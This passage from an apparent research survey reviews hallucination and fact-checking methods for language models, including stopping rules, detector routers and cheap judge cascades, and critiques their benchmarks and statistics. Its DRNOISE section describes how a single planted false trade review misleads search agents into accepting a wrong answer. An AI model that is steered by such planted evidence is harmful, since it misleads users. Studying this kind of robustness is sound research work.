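XTRUST may overlap with LEAP's training data. For *XTRUST*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,359 items in ten categories, including health, privacy and toxicity, and used Google Translate to put them into ten languages. They took the 300 items in the hallucination category from the question-answering part of HaluEval. Bao and colleagues don't state which categories or languages they sampled. If they sampled the hallucination category, they tested LEAP on translated items from a dataset it had trained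 on.

That category also has its own problems. GPT-4 averaged 47.9% on its yes-or-no questions, slightly worse than guessing. In the example Li and colleagues print, the prompt asks which of two mountains is in Pakistan but contains no answer for the model to judge. If many items are like this, planning would not help.

### An ablation that repeats HaluAgent's scores

Bao and colleagues removed parts of LEAP one after another from the Qwen version to see which ones matter. Without the review of strategies before execution, F1 on MMLU-Pro fell from 75.31 to 71.55, close to the score for flagging everything. Replacing the learned strategies with a fixed one lowered it to 55.00, and removing the tools as well lowered it to 45.42. They conclude that dynamic strategies are the main source of LEAP's performance.

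However, the fixed strategy's accuracy and F1 scores match HaluAgent's to two decimal places on all three benchmarks. A separate experiment would be very unlikely to produce six such matches, so the researchers appear to have used HaluAgent's results for that row.

HaluAgent differs from LEAP in more than its strategy. It has no separate weights for each role, no store of lessons from earlier failures and no critic to select its training records. Any of these differences could account for part of the 20-point drop. A test of planning alone would give LEAP's trained actor the same strategy for every claim and leave everything else unchanged.

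## SEAC: deciding whether another search is worth its cost

LEAP's critic scores a whole plan before the checker acts on it. SEAC (Sequential Experience-Adaptive Clarification), which Dong and colleagues published in October 2026, searches once, gets a provisional verdict from its verifier, and then decides only whether to search again. Dong and colleagues argue that confidence in the current verdict is a poor basis for this decision on its own, because it doesn't show what another search would change.

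### Uncertainty and the value of more evidence

Low confidence doesn't show that another search will help. A verifier may be unsure what Griffin said in a private conversation, but no search will find the answer if nobody wrote it down. A verifier can also be confident when its evidence is incomplete. If a claim says Griffin won the Canberra competition in 1911, and the retrieved passage confirms that he won but gives no date, the verifier may confidently accept the claim. He actually won in 1912, and one more search could have found the date. The same can happen when the evidence leaves out a name or differs in scope from the claim, such as when the claim is about all patients but the evidence covers only children.

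More evidence can even lead a verifier to give a definite verdict when it should abstain. Pavlíček and colleagues checked 193 Wikipedia claims against the tiny document stores described earlier, then against all of Wikipedia. On the 128 claims that had evidence, the verifier was right 101 times in each test. On the 65 claims labeled "not enough information", it was right 49 times with the tiny stores but only 14 times with all of Wikipedia. The tiny stores often held nothing on the subject, so the verifier abstained. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it found related pages and usually gave a definite verdict.

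In the full collections, one method generated up to three questions about each claim, ran a search for each question, and followed up on any that remained unanswered. This changed the evidence the verifier received for about four in five claims, but it corrected only 18 verdicts while making 16 correct ones wrong. The method used about 4.6 model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search.

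Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, give a rule for people who read through search results to make a decision, such as patent examiners. They should read the next document only if

ρ × EVPI > c,

where c is the cost of reading it and ρ is the chance that it contains decisive evidence. EVPI, the expected value of perfect information, is how much better the decision would be on average if the reader knew the truth. The rule has the same form as the expected-loss rule in the first section, with ρ in place of the share of errors that a search repairs.

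The value of a check also depends on the stakes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that remembers a shipping address. The agent can use the address unchecked for printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable, even though it is equally confident in the address in both cases. A check that can't change what the agent does has no value, however much uncertainty it removes. The paper's checker applies this principle, and in a simulated test it spent 34% less on checks than a static policy with the same inputs. Neither approved a harmful action, but both were very cautious, approving only 44% and 39% of actions, respectively.

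### How SEAC scores the next search

SEAC calculates

score = stop risk + expected gain − cost,

and searches again if the score is above a threshold and it has searches left. Stop risk is its estimate of how risky it would be to accept the current verdict. The two claims below are invented and have the same risk. The cost is 0.2 and the threshold 0.3.

| Claim | Similar past searches | Risk | Expected gain | Score | Decision |
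|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin's design was entry number 29 | usually found the number | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | search |
| Griffin privately disliked the site | found related pages that left the verifier less sure | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | stop |

A rule based on risk alone would treat both claims alike.

SEAC estimates the gain without knowing which verdicts were correct. After each extra search, it records

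gain = fall in stop risk + rise in evidence quality − cost.

If a search lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.3, raises the quality score from 0.4 to 0.5 and has a cost of 0.1, SEAC records a gain of 0.2. For a new claim, it finds the 20 most similar situations in its records and estimates the gain from them. The published algorithm subtracts the cost twice, once in the recorded gain and once in the score used to decide on another search.

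The recorded gains track accuracy. Dong and colleagues sorted 600 extra searches by recorded gain and then looked up the correct labels. Accuracy fell by 4 points in the lowest fifth and rose by 14 in the highest. But SEAC measures these gains after a search, so the test doesn't show that it can predict them beforehand. It also has no record of what another search would have done for claims where it stopped. And a passage that makes the verifier more certain of a wrong verdict can count as a gain, a weakness that DyDecomp's reward also has.

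Adding risk and gain can also lead to odd decisions. SEAC uses a cost of 0.10 and a threshold of 0.56. With a risk of 0.9 and an expected gain of −0.1, the score is 0.7, so SEAC searches even though similar searches made matters worse. With a risk of 0.05 and an expected gain of 0.5, the score is 0.45, so it stops even though the expected gain is five times the cost. Fletcher and Stevenson's rule avoids the first mistake because it multiplies instead of adding, so a search with no chance of finding useful evidence has zero value, however uncertain the verdict is.

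### Results on SciFact, LIAR and FEVER

Dong and colleagues tested SEAC on 300 scientific claims from SciFact, 2,297 political statements from LIAR and 19,998 claims about Wikipedia content from FEVER. Each method labeled every claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. SEAC used a small version of MiniCheck as its verifier. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the extra queries and could arbitrate the verdict.

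The fixed baselines included MiniCheck on its own and *BEVERS*, a pipeline that DeHaven and Scott (2023) tuned for FEVER. Two more came from CorXFact, a method for explainable fact-checking, and *FACT-AUDIT* (2025). The active baselines, which can search again, included FIRE and a version of the *ReAct* (2022) agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool use. The table gives accuracy and macro-F1 as percentages.

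| Type | Method | SciFact | LIAR | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | FACT-AUDIT | 66.7 / 65.0 | 45.6 / 41.2 | 60.4 / 60.2 |
| | CorXFact | 65.7 / 62.7 | 63.3 / 47.3 | 60.9 / 55.4 |
| | BEVERS | 31.3 / 26.2 | 60.2 / 48.1 | 50.8 / 44.3 |
| | MiniCheck | 36.3 / 31.0 | 59.2 / 48.1 | 55.3 / 48.9 |
| Active | SEAC | 71.3 / 70.2 | 65.4 / 52.7 | 64.0 / 63.5 |
| | ReAct | 37.3 / 32.0 | 59.2 / 48.1 | 41.6 / 33.9 |
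| | FIRE | 37.0 / 31.7 | 59.2 / 48.1 | 41.5 / 33.5 |
| | MiniCheck with extra searches | 37.0 / 31.8 | 59.2 / 48.1 | 41.4 / 33.6 |

SEAC had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, but its lead over the best fixed baseline was only 2 to 5 points. On SciFact, the 4.6-point lead amounts to about 14 claims, and the corrected p-value is 0.174, so chance could explain it. The leads on LIAR (p = 0.024) and FEVER (p < 0.001) are more secure because those datasets are much larger.

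The other active methods were all less accurate on SciFact than always answering "supported", which would be right on 124 of the 300 claims, or 41%. On FEVER, extra searches lowered MiniCheck's accuracy from 55% to 41%.

### What the shared interface may cost the baselines

These low scores may result from how Dong and colleagues adapted the methods. A shared interface makes comparisons fairer by giving every method the same documents and labels, but it can also remove the parts that made a method work.

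BEVERS is the clearest case. It labeled 80% of FEVER's test claims correctly in DeHaven and Scott's own evaluation, but only 51% of the development claims in this comparison. Both sets have equal numbers of each of the three labels, so the choice of claims is unlikely to explain the drop. SEAC's 64% is the best result in this comparison, but it is well below the 80% that BEVERS, a fixed pipeline, achieved three years earlier with the advantage of training on FEVER claims.

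The agent in *ReAct* scored 60.9% on FEVER with PaLM-540B, a very large Google model, but 41.6% here. The difference in models may explain part of that drop, since prompting *ReAct*'s agent also worked poorly with smaller versions of PaLM. With MiniCheck as its verifier, FIRE can no longer use a large model's memory to skip searches. Wang, Ma and Ni had measured 81% for FIRE on SciFact with a model with only 4 billion parameters, although they used two labels instead of three.

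Some of the baselines were designed for different purposes. The verifiers from *MiniCheck* judge only whether given documents support a text, so they don't naturally separate false claims from those that lack evidence. *FACT-AUDIT* describes a system that generates difficult test claims to expose weaknesses in other models. Dong and colleagues adapted it to label claims instead, and tested that version.

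On LIAR, all the active baselines in the table scored exactly the same as MiniCheck alone. Dong and colleagues explain that the statements are short and the evidence sparse, so extra searches often leave the verdict unchanged. Because the scores are identical, they also can't be used to compare the baselines' stopping rules.

### Whether the stopping decision produced the gain

Dong and colleagues gave every active method the same limit on extra searches, to check that SEAC didn't outperform the others merely because it could search more.

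| Dataset | Limit | Accuracy (%), SEAC / best active baseline | Extra searches per claim, SEAC / best active baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 2 | 71.3 / 39.0 | 1.00 / 0.28 |
| LIAR | 1 | 65.4 / 59.2 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| FEVER | 1 | 64.0 / 41.6 | 0.64 / 0.60 |

The limits were equal, but the methods used almost the same number of searches only on FEVER, where SEAC was 22 points more accurate. The methods also generated different queries, so even that gap doesn't come from the stopping decision alone.

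On SciFact and LIAR, SEAC ran exactly one extra search for every claim, so it behaved like a fixed pipeline with two searches. Its choice of when to stop therefore can't explain its lead on those datasets. The reported gain estimates may explain why it always searched again. On SciFact, the average estimate rose from 0.35 to 0.62 during the run, and at 0.62 any claim with a stop risk above 0.04 passes the threshold for another search. That average also looks too high, because the top fifth of the 600 recorded gains averaged only 0.32. Either SEAC rescales the gains or the figures are inconsistent.

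Even the extra searches may not account for most of the improvement. On SciFact, they corrected 52 verdicts and made 18 wrong, a net gain of 11 points. But accuracy rose by 35 points, from 36.3% when SEAC could not search again to 71.3% when it could. One variant without the uncertainty component ran no extra searches and reached 71.0%, while another variant that ran none reached only 34.0%. Dong and colleagues note that SEAC's arbitration and safety rules can change a verdict without a search, so they treat these variants as diagnostics and rely on changes to the score itself.

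Those changes give SEAC's formula some support. Accuracy on SciFact was 60.7% with stop risk alone and 65.0% with past experience alone. When Dong and colleagues shuffled the records, so that a claim's estimate no longer came from similar situations, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 68.5%. The drop was about eight claims, and changing the order of the claims alone produced a standard deviation of 1.8 points. SEAC also uses similar past cases to write its queries, so shuffling may have worsened the queries as well as the decisions.

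FEVER is the best dataset for testing the stopping decision, because SEAC searched again for only 64% of the claims there. Comparing SEAC with a version that searched again for a random 64%, with everything else unchanged, would show how much its choice of claims contributed.

### HALT: stopping when the evidence covers every step

Language models often search more than they need to when answering questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models averaged 0.62 searches on questions they answered correctly, when 0.36 would have been enough. Recognising when to stop is much harder during a search than afterwards. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) found that perfect hindsight could remove 25% of a search agent's searches on 200 questions without lowering its accuracy. On 800 other questions, a model trained to judge when to stop removed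 only 3.7% of searches, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. The model stopped the agent early on 69 questions, and on 27 of them the agent couldn't yet produce the right answer.

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) bases the decision to search again on what the evidence covers instead of on confidence. It first lists the facts an answer needs. For the question "In which country was Canberra's designer born?", these are who designed Canberra and where that person was born. After each search, a small trained verifier compares every new sentence with each fact and labels it a match, a partial match or no match. The agent stops searching once every fact has a match.

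Roh and Han tested HALT on three datasets of questions that each need several facts to answer. They used facts from the datasets' annotations, which a real system wouldn't have, and facts that a model generated from the question. The table shows the change in the number of search rounds and the change in exact-match accuracy (the share of answers that match the reference), in percentage points.

| Agent | Source of facts | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
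|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | annotations | −37% / +1.5 | −45% / −0.9 | −20% / +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | model | −17% / +0.3 | −18% / −0.1 | −2% / −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | annotations | −6% / +0.6 | −9% / −0.5 | −7% / −0.2 |

The savings with generated facts are the realistic ones, and they came with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the 3B agent answered only 8% to 31% of the questions correctly to begin with, and it searched until it hit the limit on 78% to 88% of all questions. The 7B agent nearly always stopped by itself, so HALT could save little. On HotpotQA, HALT with generated facts cut the average time per question from 47 to 41 seconds, but its verifier processed more tokens than the shorter search saved.

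HALT helped the 7B agent more by making it continue searching than by making it stop. On the 511 HotpotQA questions where the agent had stopped before the evidence covered every fact, continuing until the evidence met HALT's stopping criterion or the agent reached the search limit raised accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. Always continuing to the limit gave 31.1%, so most of the gain came from searching longer, and HALT mainly helped by identifying the questions that needed it. Across all the questions, continuing on those HALT flagged raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points with generated facts.

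In these tests, each question came with a small set of documents that contained the answer. When Roh and Han used all of Wikipedia instead, HALT found full coverage on 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, down from 67.6%, and saved only 4% of the search rounds. The agent was right on 39% of the questions with full coverage, compared with 11% overall, so coverage may be more useful for judging which answers to trust than for reducing searches.

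HALT answers questions, so a claim checker would need to list facts differently. If it looked for a match to "Griffin won in 1911", it would never find one in reliable sources and would search until it reached the limit. It should instead look for the year Griffin won and compare that year with the claim.

### Early stopping and misleading evidence

Stopping rules are most dangerous when a false document looks like a complete answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 research tasks. In one, an agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier outright, but two separate sets of records lead to Brindle Components. The agent tries the task once with these records alone and once with an added trade review that falsely names Orison Fabrication.

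| Model | Accuracy without the false document (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

Newer models may do better, but the drops of 66 to 88 points are very large for a single added document. With GPT-5.4, the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks in which the agent found a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. In one run, the agent switched from the right answer to the planted one on 68 tasks. It had found at least one truthful record in each of them, but a complete set in only 10.

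A simple model in *DRNOISE* shows how early stopping can cause this. If an agent needs m more steps to refute a false answer and has a probability s of stopping before each one, it accepts the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. With a 30% chance of stopping and four steps to go, that probability is 76%. A larger search budget doesn't help, because the agent stops before using it.

SEAC and HALT could both fail in this way. A false document that makes the verifier more certain would lower SEAC's stop risk, and SEAC would count the search that found it as a success. HALT might match the planted sentence to the fact it needs and stop, because it checks whether evidence covers a fact but not whether other sources disagree.

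Stopping later can only partly fix the problem, because GPT-5.4 sometimes gave the planted answer even after retrieving records that refuted it. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised its accuracy from 12% to 28%. Telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised accuracy to 67%, but that instruction was written with this kind of false document in mind. When GPT-5.4 was given all the records without having to search, it was right on 91% of the tasks, even with the false document present.

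## Routing each answer to a cheap or an expensive detector

SEAC and HALT control how long a search runs, and PCC also selects the kind of search. A router selects a whole detector, so it might send one answer to a checker that searches for evidence and another to a test that needs no search. Routing can raise accuracy if the detectors fail on different answers. It can save money if a cheap detector is good enough for some answers and the router can identify those answers.

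### Two kinds of detector on the same answers

Su and colleagues compared evidence-based and signal-based detectors and found that they often fail on different answers. Older fact-checking datasets didn't allow this comparison because they contain finished claims without the model signals that many hallucination detectors need. Su and colleagues' framework, UniFact, asks a model questions and records both its answers and these signals. The comparison used 500 questions from each of five datasets with known answers.

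A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled every answer by comparing it with the reference answer and supporting passages, which the detectors didn't receive. Four students checked its labels on 1,602 answers and agreed with 97.4% of the "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of the others.

Su and colleagues ran thirteen detectors that use model signals and four that compare the answer with passages from Wikipedia. They also built five hybrids. Four of them average a model-signal score with a passage-comparison score. The fifth is a router that always searches first. If the verifier finds that the passages support or contradict the answer, the router uses that verdict. If the passages are insufficient, it uses the model's uncertainty instead.

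The table gives averages calculated from the published scores for six question sets and two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B).

| Method | How it judges an answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-QA | a language model compares it with passages | 0.65 |
| LNPE | entropy of the model's predictions, adjusted for length | 0.69 |
| BERT-QA (best single method) | a small classifier compares it with passages | 0.69 |
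| LLM-QA + LNPE | average of the two scores | 0.72 |
| BERT-Q + LNPE (best average of two) | average of the two scores | 0.74 |
| Router | passages first, then uncertainty | 0.76 |

A hybrid had the top score in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, a result the paper emphasises. The router, one of these hybrids, was best in only three. It had the highest average because it usually came close to the best method, while each single method did badly on at least one combination.

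The router's worst result was 0.50, no better than guessing, for Qwen on questions that link two facts. The evidence-based checkers scored between 0.49 and 0.59 on those questions, while MIND, which reads the model's internal states, scored 0.72. The router accepts any definite verdict from its verifier, so when the verifier confidently misreads the passages, the router never uses the other signal.

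Routing alone does not easily explain one of the router's best results, a score of 0.81 on PopQA with Llama, where LLM-QA scored 0.49 and LNPE 0.59. The router's verifier could answer that the evidence was insufficient, whereas LLM-QA apparently had to decide either way. Much of the gain may therefore come from letting the verifier abstain.

This router also runs a search for every answer, so it doesn't save any searches. It uses more resources to be right more often, the reverse of the designs below that try the cheap detector first.

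A better router could gain more. Su and colleagues calculated the upper limit by assuming perfect hindsight, which no real router has, to pick the correct verdict whenever either of two methods gave it. Pairing a method that uses model signals with one that uses evidence would raise accuracy above that of the better method by 14.4 percentage points on average. The gain would be 11.8 points for two methods that both use model signals and 10.2 points for two that both use evidence.

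### When the search finds nothing

The fallback is meant for cases like the *Grinch* false alarm in the first section, where the verifier lacked the relevant passage. A failed search also led the verifier to miss a false claim that Michel Legrand and Al Burton composed the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.* A search using only the question found nothing about the composer, and the verifier accepted the answer. When the query also included the answer, the search found a passage naming Barry De Vorzon as the composer, and the verifier rejected the answer.

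Su and colleagues conclude that finding the right evidence is the main bottleneck for fact-checkers, and that including the answer in the query helps. On average, including the answer raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 for both the language model and the small classifier, a much smaller effect than the examples suggest.

Detectors that use model signals typically fail when they measure uncertainty about phrasing instead of uncertainty about the fact. Asked whether Awolnation or Foo Fighters formed first, a model correctly chose Foo Fighters, but the detector flagged the answer because the explanation could be worded in many ways. A search would help with this answer, while the *S.W.A.T.* answer needs a better search or a second signal.

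### HalluScan's router

*HalluScan* describes a router meant to cut costs. A set of decision trees predicts the risk of hallucination on a scale from 0 to 1, and the router uses that risk to choose a detector. The prediction is based on features of the question and answer, including sentence complexity, the number of names, the subject, the length, and whether there are figures or citations.

| Predicted risk | Detector | Share of answers | Extra model calls | Detector's AUROC on all answers |
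|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.4 | NLI model | 40% | 0 | 0.584 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | self-consistency: compare five sampled answers | 25% | 5 | 0.638 |
| above 0.7 | self-evaluation: the model rates its own claims | 35% | 5 | 0.688 |

The router also takes a budget and sends a high-risk answer to self-consistency instead if self-evaluation would exceed it. By the paper's count, both methods need five model calls, so this rule can't reduce the number of calls.

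The router averages three calls per answer, while using self-evaluation throughout takes five, about 1.7 times as many. The router's reported AUROC is about 0.634, compared with 0.688 for self-evaluation. Since guessing scores 0.5, the router loses about 29% of self-evaluation's advantage over guessing. *HalluScan* reports the loss as 7.8%, which is relative to self-evaluation's full AUROC.

The 0.634 is also not a test result. It is the average of the three detectors' scores, weighted by the share of answers each receives:

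0.40 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.35 × 0.688 = 0.634.

A router that assigned answers at random in the same proportions would get the same estimate, so the estimate is no evidence of whether the risk prediction works. A router that matched answers to detectors well could exceed the estimate, and a poor one could fall below it, so it is not an upper bound, as the paper claims. The same calculation gives 0.646 if the medium-risk answers also go to self-evaluation, at no extra cost.

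A measured AUROC could be much lower because it compares scores across detectors. Most of the NLI model's scores are above 0.9, while most self-consistency scores are between 0.1 and 0.3. Without rescaling, the answers the router rates safest would rank as the most suspicious.

Another problem is that *HalluScan* trained the risk classifier on the full benchmark results, so the classifier had already learned from the answers it sorted into low, medium and high risk. A fair test would need new questions, preferably on new subjects.

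New subjects matter because risk is unusually easy to predict on this benchmark. Its 600 answers come from four small models and are split equally among three datasets. About 93% of the answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were hallucinations, compared with 74% for ordinary search questions and 2.5% for school science questions. Ranking the answers by dataset alone would give an AUROC of about 0.91, far above any of the detectors. A classifier that receives the subject as a feature could learn a similar ranking. It would then predict risk very well on this benchmark but perhaps poorly on a user's questions, where the subject is a weaker predictor of whether an answer is true.

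The most thorough detector, which splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence, was not the most accurate. It scored 0.454, slightly worse than guessing. These models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently, but a router's designer needs to establish which detector is more accurate before sending answers to one that uses more resources.

### Deciding whether to check at all

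*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes HaluGate, part of an open-source system that directs requests to different language models. HaluGate first predicts from the user's request whether the response will need a factual check, as it would for "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" but not for "Write a poem about autumn." If a check is needed, a second model marks the words in the response that the available documents or tool results don't support. A third, an NLI model, sorts the marked passages into contradictions, unsupported statements and false alarms.

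In an example from vLLM, the project that develops HaluGate, a tool returns the correct facts about the Eiffel Tower (built 1887–1889, 330 metres tall), but the model answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate would mark both figures as contradictions.

*vLLM Semantic Router* reports that 40% to 60% of requests skip the check, while vLLM's article puts non-factual requests at about 35%. The percentage of time saved is smaller than the percentage of requests skipped, because every request still goes through the gate. In vLLM's timings, the gate takes 12 milliseconds and the rest of the check typically takes 64. If half the requests skip the check, the average is 12 + 0.5 × 64 = 44 milliseconds, or 31% less than checking everything without a gate. If 35% skip it, the time saved is only 16%. vLLM reports an efficiency gain of 72.2%, which would require the skipped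 requests to take much longer to check than the others.

The main evidence about the gate's errors is its 96.4% accuracy on validation data. That figure combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. Sending a poem through the check wastes a fraction of a second, while skipping the check on a factual question lets any hallucination in the answer through. The training requests also came from separate datasets, with factual ones from quiz and reading questions and non-factual ones from story prompts and code. If the validation data came from the same sources, the gate may partly have learned to recognise each dataset's style.

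llm-semantic-router's model card, *HaluGate Sentinel*, also reports that the gate correctly classified all 27 prompts in a set of borderline cases. This is encouraging, but the test is too small to rule out a substantial error rate. A gate that misclassified one borderline prompt in ten would still get all 27 right about 6% of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues write that tests of HaluGate's accuracy on standard benchmarks are still being prepared, so nobody has yet published how many hallucinations the gate lets through in practice.

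The gate reads only the request, so it will make some errors. A speech about Canberra is a creative task, but it could still contain the false claim about Sydney and Melbourne. The model card also lists pure maths problems in the "no check" group, so mistakes like the one about the full-price glasses, which FacTool missed, would go unchecked.

On the published figures, though, the model that marks unsupported words is weaker than the gate. It has an F1 of 59%, and vLLM acknowledges that it misses nearly half of hallucinations. The NLI model that runs after it can remove false alarms but can't recover missed hallucinations. If the gate passed 96.4% of factual requests on for checking, the whole system would still catch only about half of the hallucinations in their answers.

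HaluGate doesn't search for evidence. When a factual question arrives without documents or tool results, it attaches a warning that the response is unverified instead of giving a verdict, a more cautious approach than that of many checkers.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that exits early when the model appears confident. Llama 3.1 8B first answers without searching, then scores its own claims. If the score reaches a threshold such as 70, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the system searches trusted sources on the subject, then the open web, and returns an apology if neither supports an answer. It skipped the search for 20% of the questions from one benchmark.

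The evaluation can't show whether those early exits let hallucinations through. A second model compared each final answer with the one Llama gave from memory, and after an early exit the two are identical, so a hallucination would count as a tie. Haque and colleagues' results support searching on obscure questions, where their system usually won, but provide no evidence for the exit rule.

### Cheap judges and confident errors

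Cheap detectors have improved. Some are now decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 9,852 items covering five kinds of error. Each model received a definition of one kind of error and judged whether the text contained it.

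The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The cascade, described below, combines up to three decision models.

| Kind of error | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Fabricated or unverifiable | 82.7 | 82.0 | 84.6 |
| Conflicts with, or lacks support in, the supplied source | 82.7 | 82.7 | 84.6 |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
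| Breaks the user's instructions | 71.1 | 78.9 | 71.8 |

Decision models cost between 0.5% and 10% as much as GPT-6 Sol. Judging every item cost about $31 with GPT-6 Sol and 21 cents with Perplexity's decision model. Perplexity's model was the cheapest and the best on four of the five kinds of error. Decision models took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds per item, and GPT-6 Sol took 1.6 to 2.6 seconds.

Perplexity's model and GPT-6 Sol had the same headline score on errors about a supplied source, but Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound responses. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. In this dataset, that is about 297 missed hallucinations and 55 false alarms for Perplexity's model, against 56 and 499 for GPT-6 Sol. Someone who switched from GPT-6 Sol to Perplexity's model to save money would miss about five times as many hallucinations.

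The obvious way to combine cheap and expensive judges is to escalate whenever the cheap one is unsure. This depends on the cheap judge being less confident when it is wrong, which Liu, Xue and colleagues measured by AUROC. Averaged over the decision models, the AUROC was about 0.75 for fabricated claims and for conflicts with a source, 0.70 for self-contradictions and only 0.64 for broken instructions. Broken instructions were also one of the two kinds of error where the cheap judges most needed help. The judges were most overconfident on those two kinds, by 13 to 14 percentage points.

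Suppose a system sends every verdict below 90% confidence to the expensive judge. Errors made at or above that level would never reach the judge. They accounted for 10% to 30% of errors in four of the five decision models and 47% in the fifth, GPT-6 Luna. Clef made the fewest confident errors, but only a quarter of its verdicts reached 90% confidence, so the system would send the other three-quarters to the expensive judge and lose most of the saving.

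GPT-6 Sol did worst on this measure. It gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts and made 69% of its errors at that level. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-6 Sol's confidence figures are estimates it generated when prompted, while the decision models returned probabilities through their interfaces. Still, if a system ended with GPT-6 Sol and referred only its low-confidence verdicts to a person, that person wouldn't see most of its errors.

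Escalation worked where confidence was more informative. In the cascade, the best decision model for each kind of error goes first and passes its least confident verdicts to the second-best, which can pass some on to the third. On the three factual and source-based kinds of error, the cascade scored 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than the best single model. It matched or beat GPT-6 Sol at 1.2% to 3.3% of the cost, although its lead on factual contradictions could be due to chance. The researchers chose the share of verdicts to pass on using the same items they scored, but choosing it on separate items lowered accuracy by at most about half a point.

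For self-contradictions, consulting the other models didn't help, so the best cascade passed no answers on to them. For broken instructions, the best cascade gained 0.7 points but remained 7.1 points behind GPT-6 Sol. Liu, Xue and colleagues found that the decision models' errors overlapped in both categories.

They didn't test escalation from a decision model to GPT-6 Sol itself, but we can estimate the gain from their figures. If the decision model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, sending 30% of the instruction checks to GPT-6 Sol would close about 30% of the 7.8-point gap, or 2.3 points. If confidence were somewhat informative, the gain would be larger, but a system would probably still have to escalate a large share of its checks to close most of the gap.

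Choosing the judge by the kind of error looks more promising. The system would use the cascades for the first three kinds and GPT-6 Sol for self-contradictions and broken instructions. Based on the published figures, balanced accuracy would average about 81.5%, compared with 80.5% for GPT-6 Sol alone, at less than half the cost. This router needs no confidence scores because whoever sets up the check already knows which kind of error it looks for.

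Such a rule still needs testing on the user's own material, because the effects of the kind of error and the source of the text are hard to separate in these results. In one dataset, all six judges were 12 to 18 points more accurate on fabricated claims than on contradicted ones, but another dataset with the same two kinds of error showed no consistent difference. The checks on instructions and on supplied sources each came from a single dataset, so the ranking of judges on them could change with different texts.
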